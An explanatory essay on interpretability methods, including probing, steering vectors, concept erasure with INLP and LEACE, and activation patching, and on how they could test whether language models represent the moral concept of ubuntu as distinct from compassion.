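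Suppose the probe is right and the model's verdict is that the council should have kept talking so that the three families remained part of the decision. This is the most encouraging result, but the same verdict could come from the familiar idea that majorities should not override minorities. To show that the model uses the concept of ubuntu, the researcher would have to remove the information about ubuntu and find that the verdict changes to favor the vote, while the model's verdicts on stories about compassion stay the same.

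If the probe is right but the model praises the council for helping the sick, the model may not use ubuntu, or it may use the concept but give more weight to the clinic. To test this, the researcher can replace the clinic with something less urgent, such as a new roof for the meeting hall. If the model now objects to the vote, and stops objecting when the researcher removes the information about ubuntu, then it does use the concept, and it would be wrong to call the original answer "suppressed".

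The model may also object to the vote even when the probe detects nothing wrong. The mythology study attributes such cases to luck, which is a serious possibility with a yes-or-no question. But the middle layers of the counting network show that a probe can miss information that affects the answer. Before attributing the objection to luck, the researcher should reword the story several times and try probes at other layers and tokens.

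When both the probe and the model get the story wrong, the model's representation may be missing or mistaken, a distinction Harding draws. If the probe gives uncertain results on this story and many others, that suggests the model has little information about ubuntu. If the probe works well on other stories but classifies the vote as fitting ubuntu with high confidence, the model may have represented the vote as a decision by the whole community. The researcher could then change the activation until the probe classifies it correctly. If this improves the model's verdict, the model had the concept and misapplied it.

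A single story can land in any of these cells by chance, so the researcher needs many stories. As with the mythological figures, comparing the model's accuracy when the probe is right with its accuracy when the probe is wrong is more informative than the sizes of the cells.

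## Adding a direction: steering experiments on moral and cultural values

Steering can show that a model's answers respond to what a probe detects. The probe alone can't show this, because it doesn't change the answers. If adding a concept direction shifts the answers in the expected way, the later layers must respond to something in that direction. But this doesn't show that the model relies on the concept when it isn't being steered.

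Suppose a model judges stories by compassion alone, and the ubuntu direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the compassion direction. Adding an ubuntu vector of length 3 moves the activation 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 units along compassion. The verdict shifts as if the story contained more compassion, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the model uses ubuntu. To catch the mistake, the experimenter could also steer with a compassion vector of the same length, which would have a larger effect, and with the part of the ubuntu vector perpendicular to compassion, which would have none.

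*Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (2024), an early study, called the neglect of ubuntu in models' moral reasoning shocking. The later steering studies described here concern ethical theories, questionnaire values and national cultures, and they don't test ubuntu either.

### Random directions and related ones

A large enough push in almost any direction changes what a model writes, so the usual control is a random direction of the same length. Said and Shock included such controls when they steered a model towards four African countries. But random directions would not reveal the mistake in the compassion example, because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to compassion and would barely affect the verdict. The ubuntu vector would therefore pass the test easily.

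Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, used a stricter control. They compared two ethical theories. In Kantian deontology, whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, while act utilitarianism considers only how much welfare results. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they recorded activations with an instruction to apply a theory and with a neutral instruction, and took the difference as the theory's vector. They then steered the models on new dilemmas, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it applied each theory. Their measure compares a vector with its rival:

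specificity = score for a theory with its own vector − score for that theory with the rival's vector

Naming or defining a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by 0.75 to 1. The steering vectors moved both scores in the same direction. In every model, average specificity stayed below 1/12, which Xu and Sun had set as the smallest useful difference. At the higher of two strengths, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in a twentieth to a third of cases.

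This is because the vectors in each pair were very similar. Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length distinguished it from its rival, a cosine of about 0.84 to 0.90 between the two. The part they shared resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so it can detect a difference when the vectors share less.

A vector built by telling a model to judge by ubuntu could therefore mostly represent the general instruction to judge ethically. Contrasting that instruction with one to judge by compassion would remove the shared part, but the remainder may have only a weak effect. In Xu and Sun's models, steering along the axis separating the two theories they studied, at the vectors' own scale, recovered only about a tenth of the effect of prompting. Vectors built from stories might work better, because stories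 don't contain a request to apply a theory.

### Twelve Chinese values

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, ran one of the largest experiments on values tied to a particular culture. They studied the twelve values on an official Chinese list, including harmony, patriotism, integrity and the rule of law. They had a language model write dilemmas based on topics in the newspaper *People's Daily*, each with one action that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Two reviewers kept 14,400 of the 19,200 dilemmas, and the team had these translated into five languages.

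For each value, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the conflicting actions from the average for the aligned ones. They added this difference to the model's activations at the layers where the two averages were furthest apart, but only when the activation already pointed sufficiently in that direction. Across four models and four languages, agreement with the aligned actions rose by an average of 5.87 points, mostly from starting scores in the high eighties.

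The gains vary widely around the average. Two of the 16 model-language combinations, Mistral in Chinese and Llama in Russian, account for 40% of the total gain, while the largest model gained only 1.26 points on average. The scale is also unclear, because if its maximum is 100, the gain reported for a rival method would put Llama's Russian score at 106.

The vectors may not be specific to their values. The action that conflicts with a value typically favours short-term or personal gain, so all twelve may contain a general contrast between decent and selfish conduct. The main comparisons include steering at random layers, which worked less well than steering at the selected ones, but they do not include random directions or the vectors for the other eleven values. A simple test would be to add the patriotism vector on dilemmas about integrity. If it helps as much as the integrity vector, neither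 is specific to its value.

Vectors from the Chinese dilemmas also raised agreement in the other five languages, which is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on Chinese wording. But the test dilemmas were translated from Chinese, so the result is weak evidence of how speakers of those languages would describe the same values.

### What moves together

In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) measured how much steering one value changes another. They used the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers religion, authority, abortion and national pride. The other runs from survival to self-expression and covers security, trust, political action and attitudes to homosexuality.

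Survey questions often get neutral answers or refusals from models, so the researchers used 600 dilemmas with two options. Instead of asking how important religion is, for example, one dilemma asks whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones. They built the vectors from half of the dilemmas and tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on the other half. For each vector, they calculated an entanglement ratio:

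E = |change along the other axis| / |change along the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means that only the intended value moved. With steering alone, the average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. A push that moved Qwen by 10 units along one axis therefore typically moved it by about 8 along the other. The ratio also depended on the setting. In Llama, it was 0.52 for legal dilemmas and 0.81 for workplace ones. Adding a detailed description of a country's values to the prompt reduced Llama's overall ratio to 0.53 but made less difference in the other two models.

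Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.474. If both axes have a similar spread, a country that is 10 units higher on one is on average about 5 units higher on the other. Some entanglement is therefore realistic, but steering alone produced more than would be expected from the survey. Random directions would have been a useful comparison, because a direction unrelated to either axis could move the model by similar amounts along both, giving a ratio around 1.

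The steering paths for the two axes also nearly overlapped. As with the two ethical theories, a shared component might explain much of this overlap. It may be a general contrast between liberal and conservative answers, since both axes include a question about sexual or reproductive morality.

Ubuntu and compassion should be somewhat entangled too, because good-will is one of the two parts of harmony on Metz's account. The target for the ratio should therefore be the value we would expect from people who know the concept, rather than 0. Researchers could ask these people to rate a set of stories for both ubuntu and compassion, then compare the relation between their ratings with the model's ratio. They would also need to check the signs of the model's changes, because the ratio is the same whether steering towards ubuntu raises compassion or lowers it by the same amount.

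### Steering against a plain prompt

If a sentence in the prompt has the same effect as a steering vector, steering adds nothing in practice. The prompt is still useful as evidence about a concept, because it shows whether the model can produce the intended change at all.

*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) compared the two methods on a questionnaire that 1,282 Norwegians had answered about five moral foundations. Three of the six models failed an attention check of two control questions. Their average scores were close to the Norwegians' only because their answers hardly depended on the questions.

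For the other three, the researchers measured the distance to the Norwegian average in a way that counts a difference less if Norwegians themselves vary a lot in that respect. With a single foundation, this distance would be:

d² = ((model's score − human average) / human standard deviation)²

The full measure also accounts for correlations between foundations. A short persona in the prompt, describing a typical Norwegian survey respondent with moderate views, reduced the distance by 44%, 62% and 77%. In one model, when the answer scale was reversed, the persona also raised the attention-check pass rate from about 30% to 98%. The persona therefore changed both the model's apparent values and whether it engaged with the questions.

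For steering, they took the difference between one sentence about loyalty and one about betrayal. Adding or subtracting this vector changed Gemma's scores as follows:

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian average | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.6 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| No steering | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 | 5.42 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 5.67 |
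| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 1.87 |

Steering towards loyalty raised the model's authority score more than its loyalty score. Steering towards betrayal raised loyalty slightly and brought the model much closer to the Norwegian average. It also made the five scores more alike, which would reduce the unsteered model's largest errors, its very high scores for care and fairness. A smaller distance to a community's average is therefore poor evidence that a steering direction represents that community's values.

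The comparison with prompting was not very fair to steering. Each vector came from one pair of sentences, and the researchers used the same layer in every model. They chose the steering strength using a model that failed the attention check. Yu and colleagues, who used about 200 scenes per foundation and searched over layers, did get steady changes in the matching scores.

Steering helped more in two studies of cultural content. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* tested whether a model gives locally appropriate answers, such as a likely city or first name, when only the language of the question hints at the country. For cities, 43% of answers were local without help, up to 80% with steering, and 100% with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" in the prompt. On a benchmark of cultural knowledge, the figures were 75% without help, 78% with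 steering, and 86% with the added sentence. Steering therefore raised the figures less than the added sentence did, but it produced more varied and less stereotypical stories.

Much of the effect did not depend on the country. For Turkey, steering with the average of the other countries' vectors raised the share of local answers from 56% to 68%, while Turkey's own vector raised it to 70%. One option in each question was American, so the vectors could have represented little more than "not American". Steering also helped when the options came from several cultures, which makes this explanation less likely. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or currency, also made answers much more local. A vector built from ubuntu stories might work the same way, by making the model treat the setting as South African.

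In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built country vectors from sparse autoencoder features and compared steered stories with stories from prompts that named the country. In Gemma-2-9B, two judge models judged the steered story more culturally faithful in 48% of comparisons and the prompted story more faithful in 24%. For less common cultural content, the figures were 53% and 17%. The comparison favours steering because the researchers chose each country's steering strength partly by requiring it to beat the prompt's average score.

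Results also varied by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where it lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, steering won 13 of the 25 for Egypt and lost 5. Egypt was the only African country among the 22, because the study included only countries with at least 500 existing statements about them. These results concern cultural references in stories, not moral judgments.

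### Values with and without an instruction

Researchers can compute a steering vector from a model's activations on answers that express a value unprompted, or on answers that follow an instruction to express it. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two approaches for ten basic values, such as benevolence, tradition and achievement. They collected answers to real users' questions, with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. In each condition, they took the difference in mean activations between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not.

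The two vectors for a value pointed in similar but not identical directions. In the researchers' main model, adding the unprompted vector raised scores on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points across the ten values and five languages, and adding the prompted vector raised them by 2.21. After the researchers removed from each vector the part that lay along the other, the unprompted vector raised scores by only 0.47, while the prompted one still raised them by 1.62.

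This remainder seems to include a general tendency to follow instructions. When the researchers subtracted each unprompted vector from its prompted counterpart, the ten differences had an average cosine of 0.48, even though each came from a different value. Adding the average difference also improved compliance with instructions unrelated to values, such as using a particular gender in a translation.

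For ubuntu, the unprompted method seems preferable because it leaves out this tendency, but getting enough examples is difficult. A model may rarely express ubuntu unless prompted, and when it does, a labelling model may fail to identify it. Stories by people who know the concept avoid both problems, but the resulting vector would describe how the model processes ubuntu in text it is given rather than how it expresses ubuntu in its own text.

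### Strength, coherence and answer letters

Testing only one steering strength can be misleading, because weak steering may change nothing even if the direction is right, and strong steering may damage the model's answers. When Andersen and Dichas steered one model towards loyalty, authority and sanctity, it gave four different ratings across the questionnaire at a strength of 5, two at 15, and the same rating for every question at 20. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered models towards cultural knowledge and found that the lowest of three strengths worked best. Researchers should therefore report results at several strengths, and choose the final one on examples they don't use for testing.

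They also need to check that the text still makes sense. Scherbakov and colleagues had a judge model rate steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the prompt and fluency, and combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that fully expresses the concept but scores 0 for fluency gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average could give it 1.33. At the best layer and strength for each of three models, the average score was between 1.18 and 1.27. A model can lose knowledge and still be fluent, so a separate test of general ability is also useful. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's accuracy on such a test fell from 61% to 56% with a detailed prompt alone, and to 53% with both the prompt and steering.

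Steering experiments that use multiple-choice questions also need a control for the answer letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions in which A meant that a behaviour was taboo, B that it was normal and C that it was expected. They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. In all five new arrangements, steering favoured the letter that had originally carried the target meaning more than the meaning itself. In one arrangement, the preference for the old letter rose by 3.00 on a logarithmic scale, while the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33. Both figures exclude the effect of random directions.

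On another dataset of social norms, steering mostly followed the meaning, so the problem is not universal. Dang and colleagues randomised which option came first and built their vectors from the text of the options, which should reduce the risk. For part of their results, Xu, Xu and colleagues measured the probability of option A, which they define as the option that upholds the value. If that option always carried the letter A in the prompts, steering towards the letter would look like steering towards the value. Their ratings of agreement with an action avoid this particular problem.

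### Why more talk of community is weak evidence

If a steered model mentions neighbours, sharing and belonging more often, the vector could represent ubuntu, but it could also represent loyalty, village life or the vocabulary of the training stories. A judge model asked to rate how much ubuntu an answer contains may give higher scores to answers that use the same vocabulary.

Han and colleagues saw that a vector can easily make a model favour the obvious words for a value. Frequent words in the answers included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector for achievement, and "work" and "project" with the unprompted one. A vector built by telling a model to value ubuntu might similarly make it write "community" and "together" without changing its judgments.

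Asked about the council that outvotes three families and builds a clinic on their grazing land, a steered model might praise the village for coming together to care for its sick. This answer emphasizes community, but it approves of a decision that, on Metz's account, ubuntu gives reason to oppose. Steering along an ethics direction, as Ramezani and Xu did, has a similar weakness, because the model can become more approving without getting better at telling which acts a culture accepts.

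### A case on which ubuntu and compassion disagree

A stronger test uses cases where the two concepts lead to different verdicts. Not every standard example does this. In *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Connor Wright summarises Metz's answer to whether you should save your mother or a stranger. Ubuntu favours the mother because of the long-standing tie with her, but other theories can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A model that favours her after steering might only have become more loyal to family.

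Adding a second version would make the clinic story a better test. In the first version, the council takes the vote and builds at once. In the second, it keeps talking until everyone agrees, and the clinic opens two months later while sick people go on travelling to a distant hospital. The model is asked whether the council decided well and answers yes or no. Someone who considers only suffering should prefer the vote, while someone who follows Metz's account of ubuntu should prefer the longer talks.

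With log-odds defined as log(p(yes) / p(no)), the effect of steering is:

divergence = change in log-odds for the talks − change in log-odds for the vote

Adding the ubuntu direction should make this difference in log-odds positive, and adding the compassion direction should make it negative. A general preference for "yes" adds about the same amount to both log-odds, so it cancels out. It would not cancel out in a difference between probabilities, because adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73% but one of 90% only to 96%.

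A direction for protecting minorities would also make the divergence positive, so a second pair of stories should have no outvoted minority. Suppose a farmer has one free day, and a family he has never met, new to the area, is burying a father. In one version he joins the mourners and helps to cook. In the other he works that day and sends his wages to a hospital abroad, where they relieve far more pain. Ubuntu plausibly favours joining the newcomers, and loyalty gives him little reason to, since they are not yet part of his group. The predictions for approval of each act are then:

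| Direction added | Council votes | Council keeps talking | Farmer joins the burial | Farmer sends his wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approval | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Compassion | Rises | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Protection of minorities | Falls | Rises | No change | No change |
| Ubuntu | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls |

People who know the concept should confirm these verdicts before anyone tests a model, since Metz's account is only one of several. The test would also need many more pairs, because two stories could produce the predicted pattern by chance.

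The experiment should then compare the ubuntu vector with vectors for compassion, loyalty and the protection of minorities, and with random vectors, all of the same length. It should also test the stories by prompting the model to judge them by ubuntu. If even this prompt doesn't produce the predicted verdicts, the model may not have learned the concept well enough, or the stories may be unclear, and we could conclude little from a failure of the vector. The model should also give its reasons, because its verdict can fit ubuntu even when its reasoning doesn't, for example if it objects to the vote only because the families might sue.

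The stories used to build the vector need as much care as the test cases. If they include councils that seek consensus, the vector may capture only a preference for longer discussion, so these situations should appear only in the test. The contrast stories should show compassion without ubuntu in otherwise similar settings. However, Scherbakov and colleagues found that directions needed more stories to become stable when the two sides used similar words, and their pairs about honour and shame were among the slowest to do so. A carefully matched ubuntu vector may therefore need hundreds of stories on each side, and a vector built from a few dozen could fail the test because of noise alone.

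## Removing or swapping a concept: erasure and patching

Erasure and patching remove or replace information already in a model's activations, so they test more directly what the model normally relies on, which steering doesn't show.

### Projecting out a direction

The simplest form of erasure subtracts the part of an activation *h* that lies along a concept direction *w* of length 1:

h' = h − (w · h) w

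With *h* = (2, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The erased activation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its dot product with *w* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A probe with weights along *w* now gives every text the same score.

A new probe may still find the concept, because several directions can each carry part of the information. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a probe, project out its weights, train another probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label. On static vectors for words that lean male or female, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still recover the gender 85% of the time, because INLP removes only what linear probes can find.

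The four stories used earlier to compare probe directions show what can go wrong. Ubuntu shifts an activation by (2, 0) and compassion shifts it by (3, 3):

| Story | Original | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Compassion only | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Ubuntu only | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
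| Both | (5, 3) | (4, 4) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |

The first INLP probe has the direction (1, −1). After the projection, a new probe can still classify three of the four stories correctly, so INLP continues. Its second round removes the direction (1, 1), which turns all four activations into (0, 0) and erases compassion along with ubuntu.

Mean projection instead removes the direction between the two class means, which is (1, 0) in this example. One step makes the representations of stories with and without ubuntu identical and keeps compassion decodable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed their other information less.

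One step can be enough to block every linear probe. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's mean activation, so when the means are equal, the probe has no average difference to detect. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), equalizes the means while changing the activations as little as possible.

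In the example, LEACE changes an activation (x, y) as follows:

(x, y)' = (x, y) − (x − y − 1)(1, 0)

It measures ubuntu along (1, −1), where compassion has no effect, and subtracts along (1, 0), the direction in which ubuntu shifts the activations. Every story moves by only 1, and compassion still shifts the activations by the full (3, 3).

"No better than a constant guess" refers to a probe's average loss, and some information can survive erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that scores can still rank texts better than chance when the class means are equal. Suppose three stories without ubuntu score 0, 3 and 3, and three stories with it all score 2. Both means are 2, but treating lower scores as a sign of ubuntu gives an AUC of 0.67.

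The paper also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within groups. If ubuntu shifts activations one way in stories about funerals and the opposite way in stories about work, the shifts cancel in the overall means. LEACE then removes nothing, although a probe could easily detect ubuntu within either setting. Researchers should therefore check for leftover information about ubuntu separately in each setting, and also among compassionate and uncompassionate stories separately.

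### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether a model relies on a property. They removed a grammatical property from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured how well the model could still predict words. They compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. They also gave BERT the correct labels for the property after erasure and retrained its final step, to see whether the missing property could explain the drop.

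In one version of the experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time. These are the results for three of the six properties, erased at the last layer:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Where a phrase starts | 85% | 94% | 94% |

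The probe identified the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing that information didn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. This is good evidence that a model can carry information it doesn't use, at least at the layer tested. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing phrase boundaries from its middle layers did some damage, so the model may have stopped using them by the last layer.

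The damage also depends on the erasure method. INLP had to remove 264 directions to erase part of speech, and 738 of BERT's 768 to erase the grammatical relations between words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. For two of the properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so INLP gave no evidence that the model uses them. With mean projection and LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than the random control. For the 12 parts of speech, word prediction fell to 73% with INLP, 87% with mean projection and 90% with LEACE, so most of the original drop seems to have come from INLP removing other information along with part of speech.

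LEACE needs to remove only one direction for a concept that is either present or absent. Removing a random direction is therefore a weak control, because losing one direction out of several thousand rarely affects anything. A fairer control in an ubuntu experiment would be to erase another concept that a probe can decode equally well, such as whether the story takes place indoors.

Later layers of a model can also recover information erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. *LEACE* deals with this by erasing at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations changed by the earlier erasures. Removing part of speech this way raised the prediction error of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure had no effect. A cruder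 eraser raised the error to 3.24, so using only that eraser would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on part of speech. The paper recommends tests on much narrower concepts, which would include ubuntu.

### What erasure takes with it

An eraser removes whatever differs between the two sets of labelled texts, which may not be only the concept the researcher has in mind. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. This can happen because common training methods favour a wider gap between the classes, and a boundary that also uses the correlated feature can provide one.

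They tested the consequences on classifiers trained not to use a particular concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and was trained not to use the presence of negation words such as "never". Precise erasure of negation would have left its accuracy unchanged. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for erasure, INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

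This is a serious problem for ubuntu. In the four-story example, contrasting compassionate ubuntu stories with neutral ones gives the direction (5, 3). Projecting out that direction removes about 74% of the ubuntu shift's squared length and 94% of the compassion shift's. If the model's verdicts then change, the most likely reason is that the erasure removed most of the compassion shift.

LEACE would not help, because it also equalises the means of the texts it receives. As with probes, the remedy is to include stories that show one concept without the other.

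Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking each intervention before drawing conclusions from it. They train separate validation probes on new data in which the properties are uncorrelated, and use them to measure two things. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. (This selectivity is unrelated to the score that Hewitt and Liang defined for control tasks.) For a concept with two values, where *p* is the validation probe's probability after erasure, completeness is:

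completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

If the ubuntu probe still gives a probability of 0.8 after erasure, completeness is 0.4. If the same erasure lowers a compassion probe's probability from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or about 0.78, because the largest possible change was 0.9. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.53, reliability.

The experiments hid the verb in each test sentence and changed BERT's activation at that position, which encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. In the last layer, INLP had a completeness of only about a third and a selectivity of 0.78. A related method used the same classifiers to switch the encoded grammatical number, for example from singular to plural, instead of deleting it. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72. No method was reliable at every layer.

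Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure performs poorly because it creates activations that no sentence would produce. An English noun is either singular or plural, for example, so an activation with number erased matches neither. *LIBERTy* (2026), which compares methods for explaining model outputs, avoids the erasure method LEACE for the same reason when a concept only switches between two values and is never absent, such as a change from one occupation to another. It uses LEACE for disease symptoms, which can be absent.

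A story about a council that overrides three families may violate ubuntu, while a story about repairing a radio has nothing to do with it. If the eraser's training texts include violations but no neutral stories, it is unclear what an activation represents after erasure. Researchers should label each story as fitting ubuntu, violating it or irrelevant to it, and also try swapping activations between fitting and violating stories.

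### Patching two matched stories

Patching suits a swap because both activations come from real texts. Take these two sentences:

- The council talked until the families agreed, then built the clinic.
- The council talked until the families left, then built the clinic.

The clinic helps the same sick people in both, and the families lose the same grazing land. On Metz's account, only the first council sought harmony. After each sentence, the researcher asks whether the council decided in the right way, and proceeds as follows:

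1. Run the model on the first sentence and save its activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the second sentence and record the log-odds of answering yes.
3. Run the second sentence again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers continue from there, and record the new log-odds.

The effect is usually given as a share of the original difference:

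share recovered = (patched − second) / (first − second)

If the log-odds are 2 for the first sentence, −1 for the second and 0.5 after patching, the patch recovers half the difference. Repeating this for each layer and token shows which tokens carry the information that separates the verdicts at each layer. Replacing the word "left" before the first layer recovers the full difference, because it amounts to editing the sentence. Replacing the last token's activation after the last layer does too, because that activation already contains the answer. Patches between these two points are more informative.

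The two sentences need the same number of tokens so that each activation in one has a counterpart in the other. Liga and colleagues required this of every pair, such as one contrasting comforting a crying child with mocking the child. They patched one attention head at a time and ran into two problems that an ubuntu study would also face.

Almost every head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones, including heads with no special role in morality. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. Selecting heads for their large effects on moral pairs also tended to make them seem specific to morality. To check for this bias, they selected another set of heads using pairs about other standards, such as etiquette, and tested whether those heads favoured their own category just as much. Overall they did, so the apparent preference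 for morality came from the selection. A study of ubuntu could make the same comparison by selecting one set of heads on ubuntu pairs and another on compassion pairs.

Replacing a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two sentences. To test a particular concept direction, one can transfer only the part that lies along it, as Barez and colleagues describe:

h₂' = h₂ − (w · h₂) w + (w · h₁) w

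Here *h₁* comes from the first sentence and *h₂* from the second. If the verdict on the second sentence shifts towards that on the first, the information along *w* is enough to change the output. Erasure tests whether that information is necessary. The two tests can give different results, since a model with two copies of a concept may respond to a change in either copy but still work when one of them is erased.

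### Interchange interventions and the search for a direction

An interchange intervention uses patching to test a full hypothesis about how a model reaches its answer. For example, the hypothesis might be that the model computes whether the people in a story share an identity and whether they have good-will, and answers that the story shows ubuntu only if both are present.

One story describes Metz's two strangers, who press buttons to help each other, and another describes a proud old family whose members secretly ruin one another. The strangers have good-will but no shared identity, while the family has a shared identity but no good-will. If we transfer the family's shared identity into the strangers' story, the hypothesis predicts that the model will find ubuntu, although neither original story shows it. If the model instead stores only a final judgment about ubuntu, transferring that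 judgment should change nothing, because it is "no" in both stories. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

This test requires knowing where the model represents shared identity. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for that location by training a rotation of the activation space until swapping a few of the new coordinates produces the predicted answers. This can find a concept that is spread over many neurons. But the training can select any direction that changes the output correctly, whether or not the model normally uses it.

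In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching a direction can change the output through a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the answer but normally doesn't vary with the concept. They demonstrated the effect in real language models and in a mathematical example.

In a small example of the same kind, each activation has two numbers. The first is 2 when a story shows ubuntu and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the verdict, but is always 0 in ordinary stories. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a story with ubuntu, at (2, 0), into one without it, at (0, 0), gives (1, 1). The verdict changes because the second number has risen from 0 to 1. This happens because the direction mixes the two numbers, so the patch turns the ubuntu difference in the first number into a change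 in the second, which doesn't normally track ubuntu.

Patching the whole activation reveals this, because it changes (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the verdict stays the same. When a narrow patch changes the verdict but a whole patch doesn't, a dormant pathway is a likely explanation. Barez and colleagues extend the warning to steering, which can also work through pathways the model wouldn't otherwise use.

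Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the paper's definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. The first point seems right to me. Even a genuine concept direction may contain a part that the next layer ignores, so finding such a part is not a good reason to reject the direction. The dormant pathway could still produce misleading results, though, and comparing narrow with whole patches takes little effort.

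Sutter, Minder and colleagues raised a more general objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of the activations, but a concept might be stored in a more complicated way, so one could allow any reversible transformation instead. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, doing so makes it possible to match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialized language models that couldn't do the task.

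Such a flexible search could appear to find ubuntu even in an untrained model. Restricting the search to a few linear directions avoids this, but it assumes that the model represents ubuntu in a simple way. It therefore makes sense to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and on randomly labelled stories, and to test every direction on stories not used in the search.

### A full test for ubuntu

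A brief search found no study that had run such a test on a named minority moral concept. The work of Liga and colleagues is the closest match, but their categories are much broader.

For an erasure test to work, the model must already judge ubuntu correctly in cases like those in the diverging-verdict test for steering. If its verdicts simply follow compassion, the model isn't using ubuntu in those cases, so erasing the concept has no use to disrupt, although a probe might still find it.

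The stories should cover all four combinations of shared identity and good-will. Comparing the stories that have both with all the rest would mix ubuntu with its two parts, but a different contrast cancels them out:

u = mean(both) − mean(identity only) − mean(good-will only) + mean(neither)

If the model only adds a shift for shared identity to a shift for goodwill, *u* is zero. If it also encodes that the two occur together, *u* points in the direction of this extra information. Computing *u* serves the same purpose as measuring how much of an ubuntu direction lies outside the span of the compassion and loyalty directions, but doesn't require separate texts for those two concepts.

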